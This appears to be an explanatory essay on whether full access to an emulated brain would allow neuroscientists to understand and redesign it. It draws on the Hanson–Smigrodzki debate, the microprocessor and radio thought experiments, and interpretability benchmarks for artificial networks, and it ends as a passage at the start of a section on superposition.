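# Reverse-engineering an emulated brain: what artificial neural networks and neuroscience suggest

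## What full access to an emulated brain means, and why its value is disputed

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical computer model of one particular brain. Making one would involve scanning the brain in fine detail, rebuilding its cells and connections in software, and running the result on a computer. The emulation should then behave as the original person would. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human, though partial models exist for much smaller nervous systems, such as those of a worm and a fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

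An emulated brain would run as a program, so every quantity in it would sit in a computer's memory, where an operator could read, copy and overwrite it. A neuroscientist studying it would therefore escape most of the practical barriers that slow work on living tissue. People who agree that emulation will work still disagree about whether this access would give enough understanding to redesign the brain.

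### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by reproducing in software what the old processor and memory did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applied the word to brains and distinguished it from "simulation". In its usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

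They also give a mathematical version. A system has a state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that also depends on the current input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system only if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a model that gives the right outputs only because of how G works.

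Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The model's inner workings need not correspond to anything in the writer's head, so someone who wants to change a brain would learn little about the writer's by experimenting on them.

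An emulation can be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate quantity, which researchers would measure by comparing the model's predictions with biological recordings. Perfect agreement is out of reach. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until two runs no longer resemble each other, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains such dynamics. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then diverge from the original about as much as the original might have diverged from themselves if they had lived through the same events again from the same starting point.

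The largest gamble in brain emulation is that large-scale behaviour does not depend on detail below some scale, just as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, and if brains resemble them in this respect, emulation fails. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions, and most workshop participants expected the right one to lie between the fourth and the sixth. At the fourth, the model tracks each neuron's firing and the state of its connections. At the sixth, it also tracks voltages, ion channels and the concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals in each compartment of each cell. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

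### What an operator could do

Full access is the ability to read, copy, replay and overwrite every variable of a running system. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for brains. Most neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once.

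Suppose an emulated woman hears the name of an old schoolfriend and remembers his face. Just before playing the name, the operator saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the state of every modelled cell and connection, and then records every neuron while she remembers. The operator then restores the snapshot and plays the name again, and she hears it as if for the first time. This is impossible with a living person, because the first hearing leaves traces that alter the response to the next one. On the replay, the operator can delete a neuron or clamp it, holding its activity at a fixed value whatever its inputs do, and see whether she still remembers the face.

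Copying an emulated brain allows controlled experiments. The operator can start a thousand copies from one snapshot and weaken a single connection in half of them. If the operator pairs each altered copy with an unaltered one and gives both the same sequence of random numbers to stand in for the brain's noise, any difference between the two comes from the weakened connection. Because of chaos, though, a trivial change can scramble the exact timing of spikes all over the brain without affecting anything the woman would think or say. So the operator would have to repeat the comparison under many noise sequences and look at what the copies usually do.

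The economist Robin Hanson described much of this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He expected uploads to have extra wiring that would let anyone cheaply read and write a brain state, and he noted that experimenters could rerun a trial from an identical starting point, though he did not advocate such experiments. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of an economy in which copied emulations ("ems") do most of the work, he estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own time.

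Speed is another attraction. Rafal Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, a thread on the Extropy mailing list, described his own failed search for genes that wire part of the brain. Altering a mouse, reading the effect and starting the next round took him and others like him between six months and a couple of years, while changing a line of code and seeing the first result can take five minutes. He put the difference at about four orders of magnitude in time and cost, and was pessimistic about neuroscience until researchers could load neuronal circuits into computers. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* makes the more modest case that accurate emulations would let researchers run at least some experiments digitally before trying them in living brains, for example in mental health research.

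However, an operator with full access can read only the variables that the model contains. A spiking model does not include protein concentrations, so if a slow change in proteins makes a memory last, the operator cannot discover this by reading the model.

### Artificial networks as the nearest existing case

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j), where w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, b_j is the constant and φ is the simple function. The values a_j, called activations, change with every input. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly units influence each other. A program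 gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Weights are a rough counterpart of the connections between neurons, and activations of the neurons' momentary firing. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network uses to recognise a cat or complete a sentence, which are contained somewhere in the weights.

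Researchers already have full access to artificial neural networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* contrasts this with the position of neuroscientists, who can record from a limited number of neurons, with little freedom to choose them, and can present a limited number of stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return later to exactly the same units. The researcher also has the complete wiring, including the strength of every connection, whereas in neuroscience it takes a major effort to obtain even a connectome, the wiring diagram without connection strengths. No other complex system that learned its abilities can be examined this fully, so artificial networks are the best available evidence on what full access yields. They are an imperfect match for brains, because a unit is far simpler than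 a neuron and a brain keeps changing its own connections while it runs, whereas a trained network's weights normally stay fixed.

Full access to artificial neural networks did not by itself bring understanding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that these networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Throughout that time, their owners could read every number in them. The change came when some researchers, Chris Olah among the first, began systematically trying to identify the internal parts of trained networks and explain how they interact. This field is now called mechanistic interpretability.

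### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could build a brain emulation without already understanding the brain. An emulator requires a database with all the necessary low-level information about one brain and a set of local update rules, which state how each component changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. The computer repeatedly applies these rules to every component to calculate the next state. If some large-scale rhythm of firing matters for thought, and the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model will produce it even if the modellers do not know about it. Knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and responds is also different from knowing why it is wired that way. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it entirely possible to know all the parts and interactions of the brain and still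 lack insight into how these produce intelligence.

In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains the same idea by contrasting two ways of moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. Or the programmer can write an emulator for the old machine and run the old program on it unaltered, which requires understanding the machine but not the program.

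The roadmap itself qualifies the claim, since modellers need some theory to know which data are relevant and some knowledge of large-scale brain activity to tell whether their model works. A coarse model needs less computing power but far more understanding of what brain regions compute, while a fine-grained one rests on better-understood physics but needs enormous computers.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, thought these qualifications too weak. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he said that the roadmap concentrated on acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out an unknown component's function from its input and output signals. Zanichelli and colleagues support his view. They report that recordings of undisturbed activity are often insufficient to settle a model's parameters, and that nobody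 can yet infer function directly from structure. The work can be laborious even for a simple pattern. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Researchers knew they were looking for this pattern, but still needed decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual cells. Someone who did not know what the cells were for would have had trouble even noticing that the model was wrong.

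The effort may therefore teach researchers a good deal along the way. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that they are very unlikely to reach a whole emulation without first learning enough to emulate parts or aspects of the brain, possibly including some of what makes human brains powerful. Koene went further and asked whether having a good model of something already counts as understanding it, as biologists increasingly assume. His standard seems adequate for predicting what an undisturbed brain will do next. It is less adequate for changing a brain, because even with a working model, people would have to find by trial which of its billions of numbers to alter to get a chosen effect.

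### Hanson and Smigrodzki on undocumented code

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains will remain poorly understood. His scenario still includes a stage with a thousand useful tweaks. In the 1994 essay, he allowed that people might eventually learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify uploads substantially, for instance by merging copies, which would end the age of uploads.

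Hanson (2016) defended this position on the Extropy list in June 2016, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, by comparing the brain to software. Programmers write source code, which has meaningful names, comments and some visible structure. A compiler turns this into object code, a long string of machine instructions without names or comments. In "spaghetti" code, the parts jump into one another so freely that a change in one place can have effects anywhere. Hanson asks his readers to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs, all spaghetti and all in object code, and trying to extract from them a generic financial system that could do the same work. He considers the human brain to be a case of this sort. Someone who holds the object code already has full access, since they can read every byte, halt the program, alter it and run it again, but they don't know what the bytes are for.

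Smigrodzki replied that emulations, or ems, would differ from old software in important ways. Programs come in many languages and structures, while ems would all be minor variations on one theme. Whole scientific disciplines describe the brain at many levels, and their descriptions would serve as the comments that old software lacks. He also held that a brain organises itself from a small number of principles. His main evidence concerned modularity, the property of having parts that one can handle separately. Brain-machine interfaces move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing, bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures. He reasoned that if such crude equipment finds a usable division of the brain, ems, with "random access to all cell states", will do much better. An em could isolate its most important memories and attitudes, protect them, and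 remove accumulated clutter.

Hanson was not persuaded. He answered the point about learning by arguing that decades-old statistical software also learns from data, and that someone with only its object code would have the same problem. He wrote that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical programs, need only a few principles without masses of other detail, or use the same "language" in all their parts. He also cited software rot, the tendency of old programs to become harder to alter as changes pile up. Programmers try to reverse it by reorganising the code, with limited success. In his book, Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible in the same way and retire within a few centuries of subjective time. He considered the electrodes a single data point, and it seemed to him "wishful thinking" to conclude from them that a brain would be vastly easier to modify.

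Hanson has the stronger argument about the electrodes. An interface of this kind picks up signals at a convenient boundary and replaces what lies beyond, much as a clerk could intercept a payroll program's output on its way to the printer without knowing how the program calculates tax. Three months earlier, Smigrodzki had also conceded that the midbrain and the structures below it are spaghetti-like and hardwired, and that only the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia are highly modular. He thought this unimportant for intelligence, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to change sleep, appetite or arousal, which depend heavily on those lower structures. Hanson had warned that even a small part of the brain could take a long time to replace if its design was complicated.

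Hanson's own case, though, rests on an analogy to software that is weaker than it seems. Object code is hard to decipher, but people do decipher it. And even if old financial programs are hard to understand, a brain would not necessarily take as long to understand, given thousands of researchers and unlimited repeatable experiments. In 2016 neither man could point to a complex system that had learned its abilities, that people had full access to, and that they had seriously tried to reverse-engineer.

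How researchers built the emulation would also matter. They could measure how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, map all the connections, and run the whole without knowing what any part is for. At best, this would produce an opaque block of data that behaves like the person and mostly just breaks if someone changes it at random. Alternatively, they could reverse-engineer the brain by first working out what its parts do and which learning rules they follow, then building a system on those principles. The system's owners could change it deliberately, for example by growing a version with ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or by replacing its innate drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. For this reason, some advocates of reverse engineering would feel safer with the opaque copy, and regret that they see no practical way to make one.

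The claim that an opaque copy would break at the first alteration is probably too strong, since living brains tolerate alcohol, small strokes and the steady loss of cells. But surviving a random change does not mean the brain has improved, and it does not show which changes would improve it.

### Tweaks, edits and redesigns

Hanson and Smigrodzki talked past each other partly because "modifying" a brain can mean operations that require very different amounts of knowledge. A tweak changes one or a few global settings, such as raising the strength of every connection that uses the neurotransmitter serotonin by ten percent, and requires no knowledge of how the system works. Hanson already imagined combining the equivalent of neuroactive drugs with reruns from identical starting points in his 1994 essay, and an operator could extend this by trying ten thousand settings on ten thousand copies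 and keeping the best. Such a search might well produce a sharper or calmer mind, but it might also shift the person's values, which the operator was not measuring.

An edit changes one identified mechanism and is meant to leave the rest alone. Suppose a man has feared dogs since one bit him. The operator would have to find and weaken the connections that hold this fear without impairing his ability to recognise dogs, his memory of the bite or his sensible caution around wolves. Full access makes it trivial to weaken connections, but finding the right ones and knowing what else they do is hard.

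A redesign is a planned change to how a system works, whose effect the designer predicts before trying it. Smigrodzki's proposal for old ems is an example. To give a mind with two centuries of experience the learning ability it had at twenty, and keep its memories, a designer would need to know why the ability declined, where the memories are stored, and whether restoring the ability would also make the old memories easy to overwrite.

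The test of whether someone understands a brain well enough for this is whether they can predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried. In the case of the dog, the researcher would write down in advance what the man will and will not do after the edit, then run an edited copy beside an untouched one. One correct prediction could be luck, but a series of them about different kinds of changes could hardly be. Trial and error cannot replace such predictions, however easy it is to make copies, because trials cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and an altered person may live for decades and face situations that nobody thought of.

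## Trying neuroscience's methods on a machine already understood

A neuroscientist who explains how part of the brain works has no known answer to check the explanation against. One way around this is to try the same methods on a machine whose design people already know. If the methods cannot uncover that design, there is reason to doubt what they would uncover in an emulated brain, however much data it supplied.

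### Repairing a radio by cataloguing its parts

In the early 2000s, biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) complained that the field had nevertheless stalled, and that the number of papers was confusing even their reviewers. He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems in general. To test their approach on a problem with a known solution, he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

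Lazebnik then imagined biologists trying to repair the radio. They would buy many identical working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose loss silences the radio, trace it to a long extendable metal rod, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would find a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod, and the two groups would argue until someone found a switch that determines which one the radio needs. (The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for two wavebands, and the switch selects the band.) The biologists would end up with a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

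The list would sometimes help. If a component is black and smells burnt but is red in a working radio, replacing it will probably bring the music back. But the old radio also had adjustable components, and a badly adjusted one looks the same and has the same connections as a well adjusted one. Lazebnik thought the biologists would need extraordinary luck to repair a radio that was out of tune, whereas a trained repairman could do it. He attributed the difference to language, because an engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules, gives the value of each component, and lets the reader recognise familiar groups such as an amplifier.

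Lazebnik's radio is a thought experiment, but it carries over well to emulated brains. A brain's adjustable components are the strengths of the connections between its neurons, and a human brain has an enormous number of them. An operator with full access to an emulation could read every setting but would not know what it should be. The emulation already has much of what Lazebnik asked for, since it is a formal, quantitative description of every modelled part. It lacks the engineer's grouping of parts into functional units such as amplifiers, and the question is whether existing methods could recover such a grouping from complete data.

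### The chip and its known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Jonas explains the choice of a chip in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists cannot tell whether their analysis algorithms are useful until they have the data, or whether the data are useful until they can test the algorithms. Because people designed the chip at every level, researchers can test the algorithms on it now.

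An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and mapped the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The team used this map to write a simulation that tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of the chip, and ran each for ten seconds from start-up with nobody playing.

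Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts of the chip. These include registers, which each hold one small number, and the arithmetic unit, which can add the numbers in two registers. The processor stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit's adder consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard analyses of neuroscience would lead towards it.

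### What each analysis found and missed

They began with the wiring map, using an algorithm they had developed to sort neurons into types by their connections. It divided the transistors around three registers into several groups. One group held information in step with the chip's clock. Others mostly worked as inverters, which turn a one into a zero and vice versa, and another controlled how the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These distinctions are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" reflect position in the circuit. The groups also do not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

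For the removal experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw a game's first picture. Strictly speaking, they removed nothing, since they disabled a transistor by forcing it permanently on. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on this test, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

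Each transistor in the chip helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits. The designers did not assign any transistor to a game, so "Donkey Kong transistor" is a misleading name for one that only *Donkey Kong* needs. Suppose a jammed transistor makes the adder give wrong answers for certain pairs of numbers. If *Donkey Kong* adds such a pair while starting up and the other two games do not, only *Donkey Kong* will fail, though a fourth game might fail as well. Disabling the transistor to delete *Donkey Kong* would damage the chip's arithmetic for every program. Likewise, if weakening some connection in an emulated man's brain removes his fear of dogs, this does not prove that the connection stores that fear.

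The experiment would also have counted a transistor that matters only later in a game as having no effect, and forcing transistors off might have given different numbers. Jonas and Kording thought removals would have taught them much more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, at every step.

Jonas and Kording next drew tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds as some property of the stimulus varies, such as the angle of a line on a screen. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel the chip had displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting it, and the apparent tuning probably arose because different stages of the game differ in both brightness and transistor activity. A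 neuron could appear tuned to a property for the same reason, without computing that property.

Correlations were no more informative. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost independent, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent was bad at predicting how many would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, and researchers often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. But they can't learn much from this pattern alone, because a chip with very simple interactions also produces it.

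Electrodes in the brain also pick up the local field potential, the summed activity of many cells near the tip. As an equivalent, Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching over areas of the chip. Different areas had different rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies much as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists take this weakening as evidence that the brain organises itself to sit at a critical point between order and disorder. That is hard to believe of a processor, whose rhythms are by-products of its computation. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

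Jonas and Kording used the same area averages to infer which parts of the chip influence others. Their method, Granger causality, tests whether one area's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits (flags that record facts about the last result) and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect. It also wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They could tell which findings were true because they had the chip's design, but a neuroscientist studying a brain would have no equivalent.

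Finally, they used dimension reduction to look for a few signals that, added together in different proportions, would reproduce most of the activity of all 3,510 transistors. They settled on six and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know to be important in the chip. Two closely followed the clock, one of them in opposite phase, and another followed the signal that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. These three reflect real features of the chip, but knowing that it has a clock and alternates between reading and writing does not explain how it adds or how it decides which instruction comes next.

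Every analysis therefore found something real, but none revealed the processor's hierarchy of instructions, registers, adders and gates. Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data is not enough for understanding. Their critics disagree about what was missing.

### Studying behaviour first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, attribute the failure to studying the chip before studying the game. They build on David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Marr thought it hopeless to infer the procedure from the parts alone, and compared this to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers. Krakauer and colleagues think that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour. They think even a complete recording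 of a real game would not have helped, because the researchers had no hypothesis about what the chip was doing and so could not choose among the many patterns in the data. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game. She would note how the figures move, how the score changes and how the screen responds to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

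Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how the barn owl locates sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this time difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears would travel along lines that delay them by different amounts, to detectors that respond only when both signals arrive together. Which detector responds would indicate where the sound came from. Later experiments on barn owls found delay lines and detectors of this kind. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that even extensive recordings would have led anyone to this explanation without Jeffress's theory.

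Gerbils, however, use a different procedure to locate sounds. Researchers can learn from behaviour what problem a brain solves, but they have to look inside to learn which of several possible solutions it uses, and a redesigner needs to know that. Locating a sound is also an unusually easy problem to state. It is much less clear what problem a person's sense of humour or grief solves. Emulation would help with part of this criticism, since an emulated person can talk, play games and go about ordinary life while the operator records everything, but researchers would still have to come up with the hypotheses themselves.

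### What large recordings can reveal

The chip data may also have been uninformative because the chip did so little. When researchers record hundreds of neurons in an animal, a much smaller number of underlying signals usually accounts for most of the activity. This number is called the dimensionality of the data. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, asked why it is so low. The brain might be simple, or the animal might only be doing something simple.

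Gao and Ganguli's explanation uses a quantity they call neuronal task complexity (NTC). Roughly, it measures how many distinct activity patterns could occur in an experiment, given how many situations the experiment covers and how gradually activity changes between them. When a monkey reaches for targets in different directions, only the direction and the time since the reach began vary, so the NTC is small. Gao and Ganguli proved that the dimensionality of the data cannot exceed the NTC. If the NTC is what limits the dimensionality, recording more neurons without giving the animal a harder task will not increase it. They report that the task does set the limit in recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions.

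They also calculated how many neurons are enough. If K is the number of task parameters and ε the acceptable fractional error, a researcher has to record about

M ≥ (1/ε) · K · log(NTC)

neurons to recover the shape of the activity. The number grows only with the logarithm of the NTC, and does not depend on the size of the brain.

That calculation assumes that researchers average over many repetitions. For single events in a noisy recording, Gao and Ganguli found that the number of neurons M and the number of situations P must both exceed K, where K now stands for the dimensionality of the activity. They also found that the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by √(MP) must exceed K. If K is 20 and the ratio is 0.1, MP must exceed 40,000, so 200 neurons in 200 situations would roughly suffice, as would 100 neurons in 400.

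This is good news for neuroscientists, who would otherwise have to wait more than a century to record a million neurons at once, at the rate of progress that Gao and Ganguli describe. But the formula for M depends on the activity being spread fairly randomly over the neurons. A small sample could miss a few special cells that control all the others. Full access to an emulated brain removes that risk, and an operator could also put many copies of the emulated person in very different situations. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor, but only during the start-up of three games, and they acknowledged that many aspects of the chip's computation would not show up in such data.

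Even a perfect description of the activity doesn't amount to understanding it, though. Gao and Ganguli borrow their standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. By this standard, nobody understands the woman's brain if running the emulation is the only way to find out what she will do. Gao and Ganguli recommend a series of progressively simpler models, each of which predicts some aspect of behaviour, because comparing them shows which biological details matter.

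They also recommend studying all the possible circuits that would do the same job. Researchers who did this for the network that controls cell division in yeast found an enormous number of alternatives that fit the data, of which only 3 percent were more robust than the natural one. Someone redesigning a brain could learn from such a study which of its features are accidental and how rare improvements are.

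### Prediction without understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that accurate prediction increasingly comes without understanding. Her main example is the decoder, the program in a brain-machine interface that turns activity in the motor cortex into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. Decoders in the 1980s added up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's firing rate. This method wrongly assumed that preferred directions are evenly distributed and that firing varies with direction in one simple way, but it was easy to follow how it worked. If the "down" neurons fire strongly and the "left" neurons moderately, the arm moves down and a little to the left. Later decoders also used expectations about the movement's path to smooth out noise. The most recent ones are artificial neural networks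 trained on recordings. They reach targets faster and cope better when the neurons' responses change from day to day, but the people who built them cannot say how firing relates to movement.

Chirimuuta finds the same development in models of vision. Simple models can predict a cell's response to bars and dots of light, and trained networks can predict its response to photographs and films. She expects the trade-off to persist even if researchers get better at explaining trained networks, because the networks will remain harder to grasp than the old models. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* raises a similar worry. It describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that was trained on simulated orbits and could predict how planets would move but had not learned the laws that govern their motion. Someone who knows the laws can also work out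 what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy, and redesign depends on answering such questions.

Chirimuuta limits her claim to networks that imitate only the relation between stimulus and response, and whose units do not stand for real neurons. An emulation's parts stand for cells, so a researcher can use it to test ideas about particular mechanisms. Her trade-off also does not prevent a researcher from keeping the full emulation for accurate prediction, writing a simple model of one mechanism, and using the emulation to find where the simple model goes wrong. The simple model would not explain the whole brain, but it might be enough for editing one fear.

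### Whether a chip is a fair test

In an article in Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, objected that chips and brains are "not really comparable". He said that one group's failure to work out a processor does not mean that neuroscience, which has spent decades developing specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain. He agreed that data is necessary but not sufficient, and hoped for theories that derive the brain's organisation from deeper principles, as Newton derived the motions of the planets.

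Jonas and Kording accept that the chip and the brain differ greatly. Neurons work with continuous quantities, have far more inputs than transistors, and operate slowly but in parallel. They point out, however, that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has a few thousand parts of one type, a clear architecture, and no randomness. Lazebnik had made a similar argument about his radio, that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

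That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a method can suit brains better than chips. Tyler Benster makes this case in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, where he compares the chip study with an experiment on larval zebrafish. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly all the neurons of a fish while it swam to hold its place against an apparent current, then destroyed small groups of cells with a laser. The damage usually changed the swimming subtly, while a damaged chip tends either to run or to crash. Benster suggests that mapping modules may teach researchers more about brains than about computers. But some of the results were puzzling, such as the fish swimming more often after losing an area that scientists thought was important for swimming.

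Benster mainly objects that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. The zebrafish researchers also activated small groups of neurons and watched which others responded. On a chip, someone could apply voltages to a single transistor and soon learn what it does. They could then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and set the states of a larger circuit to recognise an adder from its outputs. Combined with the wiring map, these experiments might eventually reveal the hierarchy the engineers designed. Benster doubts that the procedure would transfer easily to the brain, since nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

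An advocate of emulation could reply that full access allows experiments that biology forbids. Jonas and Kording already had full access to their simulated chip, which was deterministic, and they could have forced any transistor into any state at any moment. They chose to use the methods that neuroscientists commonly use. Their results are therefore strong evidence that those methods fail even with complete data, but much weaker evidence about what better experiments could achieve with the same access.

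In a better experiment, a researcher could repeatedly start the chip from the same state, give it the same instruction with different pairs of numbers, and note which transistors respond to both numbers. They could then disable these one at a time and see which sums come out wrong. This would probably locate the adder quickly, but only if the researcher already suspects that the chip adds and knows how it represents numbers. Jonas and Kording likewise say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. Nobody has a comparable list of operations for the brain. Emulation would make it easy to test a guess about what a circuit does, and a computer could even test millions of guesses, but a person or program would still have to come up with the right one.

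### Networks with a known algorithm

A processor is also a poor stand-in for a brain because engineers designed it, while a brain acquires much of its organisation by learning. Artificial networks learn too, and according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscientists have applied their methods to them, including tuning curves and ablation (switching off a part to see what fails). But an ordinary trained network, like a brain, has no known correct explanation to check the results against, so researchers have started to make networks whose workings are already known.

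*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do, such as looking up information at other positions in a text. A program might count how often each letter occurs in a word. Because the compiler sets the weights to carry out the program, its user knows what they do. A researcher can then give the network, without the program, to a method meant to find circuits, and count how many of the circuit's real parts it finds and how many irrelevant parts it includes. Other researchers have used Tracr this way to evaluate an automatic circuit finder.

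A fair evaluation needs many such networks, but RASP programs are difficult to write. *TracrBench* (2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. Language models wrote the programs, and people filled in where the models failed.

But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a real network. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers trained under an extra constraint that forces them to follow a known Tracr circuit. During training, the program runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations of one part from one run into the other. It then adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would under the intended algorithm, and until parts outside the circuit don't affect the output. Another network, with six layers, was trained to work out which person in a sentence receives something.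 It follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

These networks are a fairer test than a chip for methods that people might one day use on an emulated brain. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on anything harder. Success is less conclusive, because the networks are small, each does a single task, and somebody was able to write down each algorithm beforehand. A network that learns freely may arrive at a procedure that no programmer would have thought of, and a brain may well have done so.

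## Finding the parts that carry meaning

Anyone who explains a machine as a set of interacting parts has to decide what the parts are. On the 6502 chip, the natural choice was the transistors, which the engineers had already grouped into gates and registers. In an artificial neural network, the natural choice is the unit, and early researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped that each unit would stand for one thing. Some do, such as units in image-recognition networks that respond to curves and little else. But many units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, call such units polysemantic and treat them as a major obstacle to understanding networks.

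Units that respond to several unrelated things also make a network harder to edit, for the same reason as the "Donkey Kong transistors". If a unit responds to both cats and cars, deleting it to stop the network recognising cats would also impair its recognition of cars.

Meaning may lie in patterns across many units. A layer passes on all its activations together, so a pattern across a thousand units can influence later layers as easily as one unit can. Researchers call a pattern that stands for one thing a feature. A pattern is a list of numbers, one per unit, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per unit. The arrow's direction shows which feature is present, and its length shows how strongly.

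### Three features in two units

The leading explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to draw.

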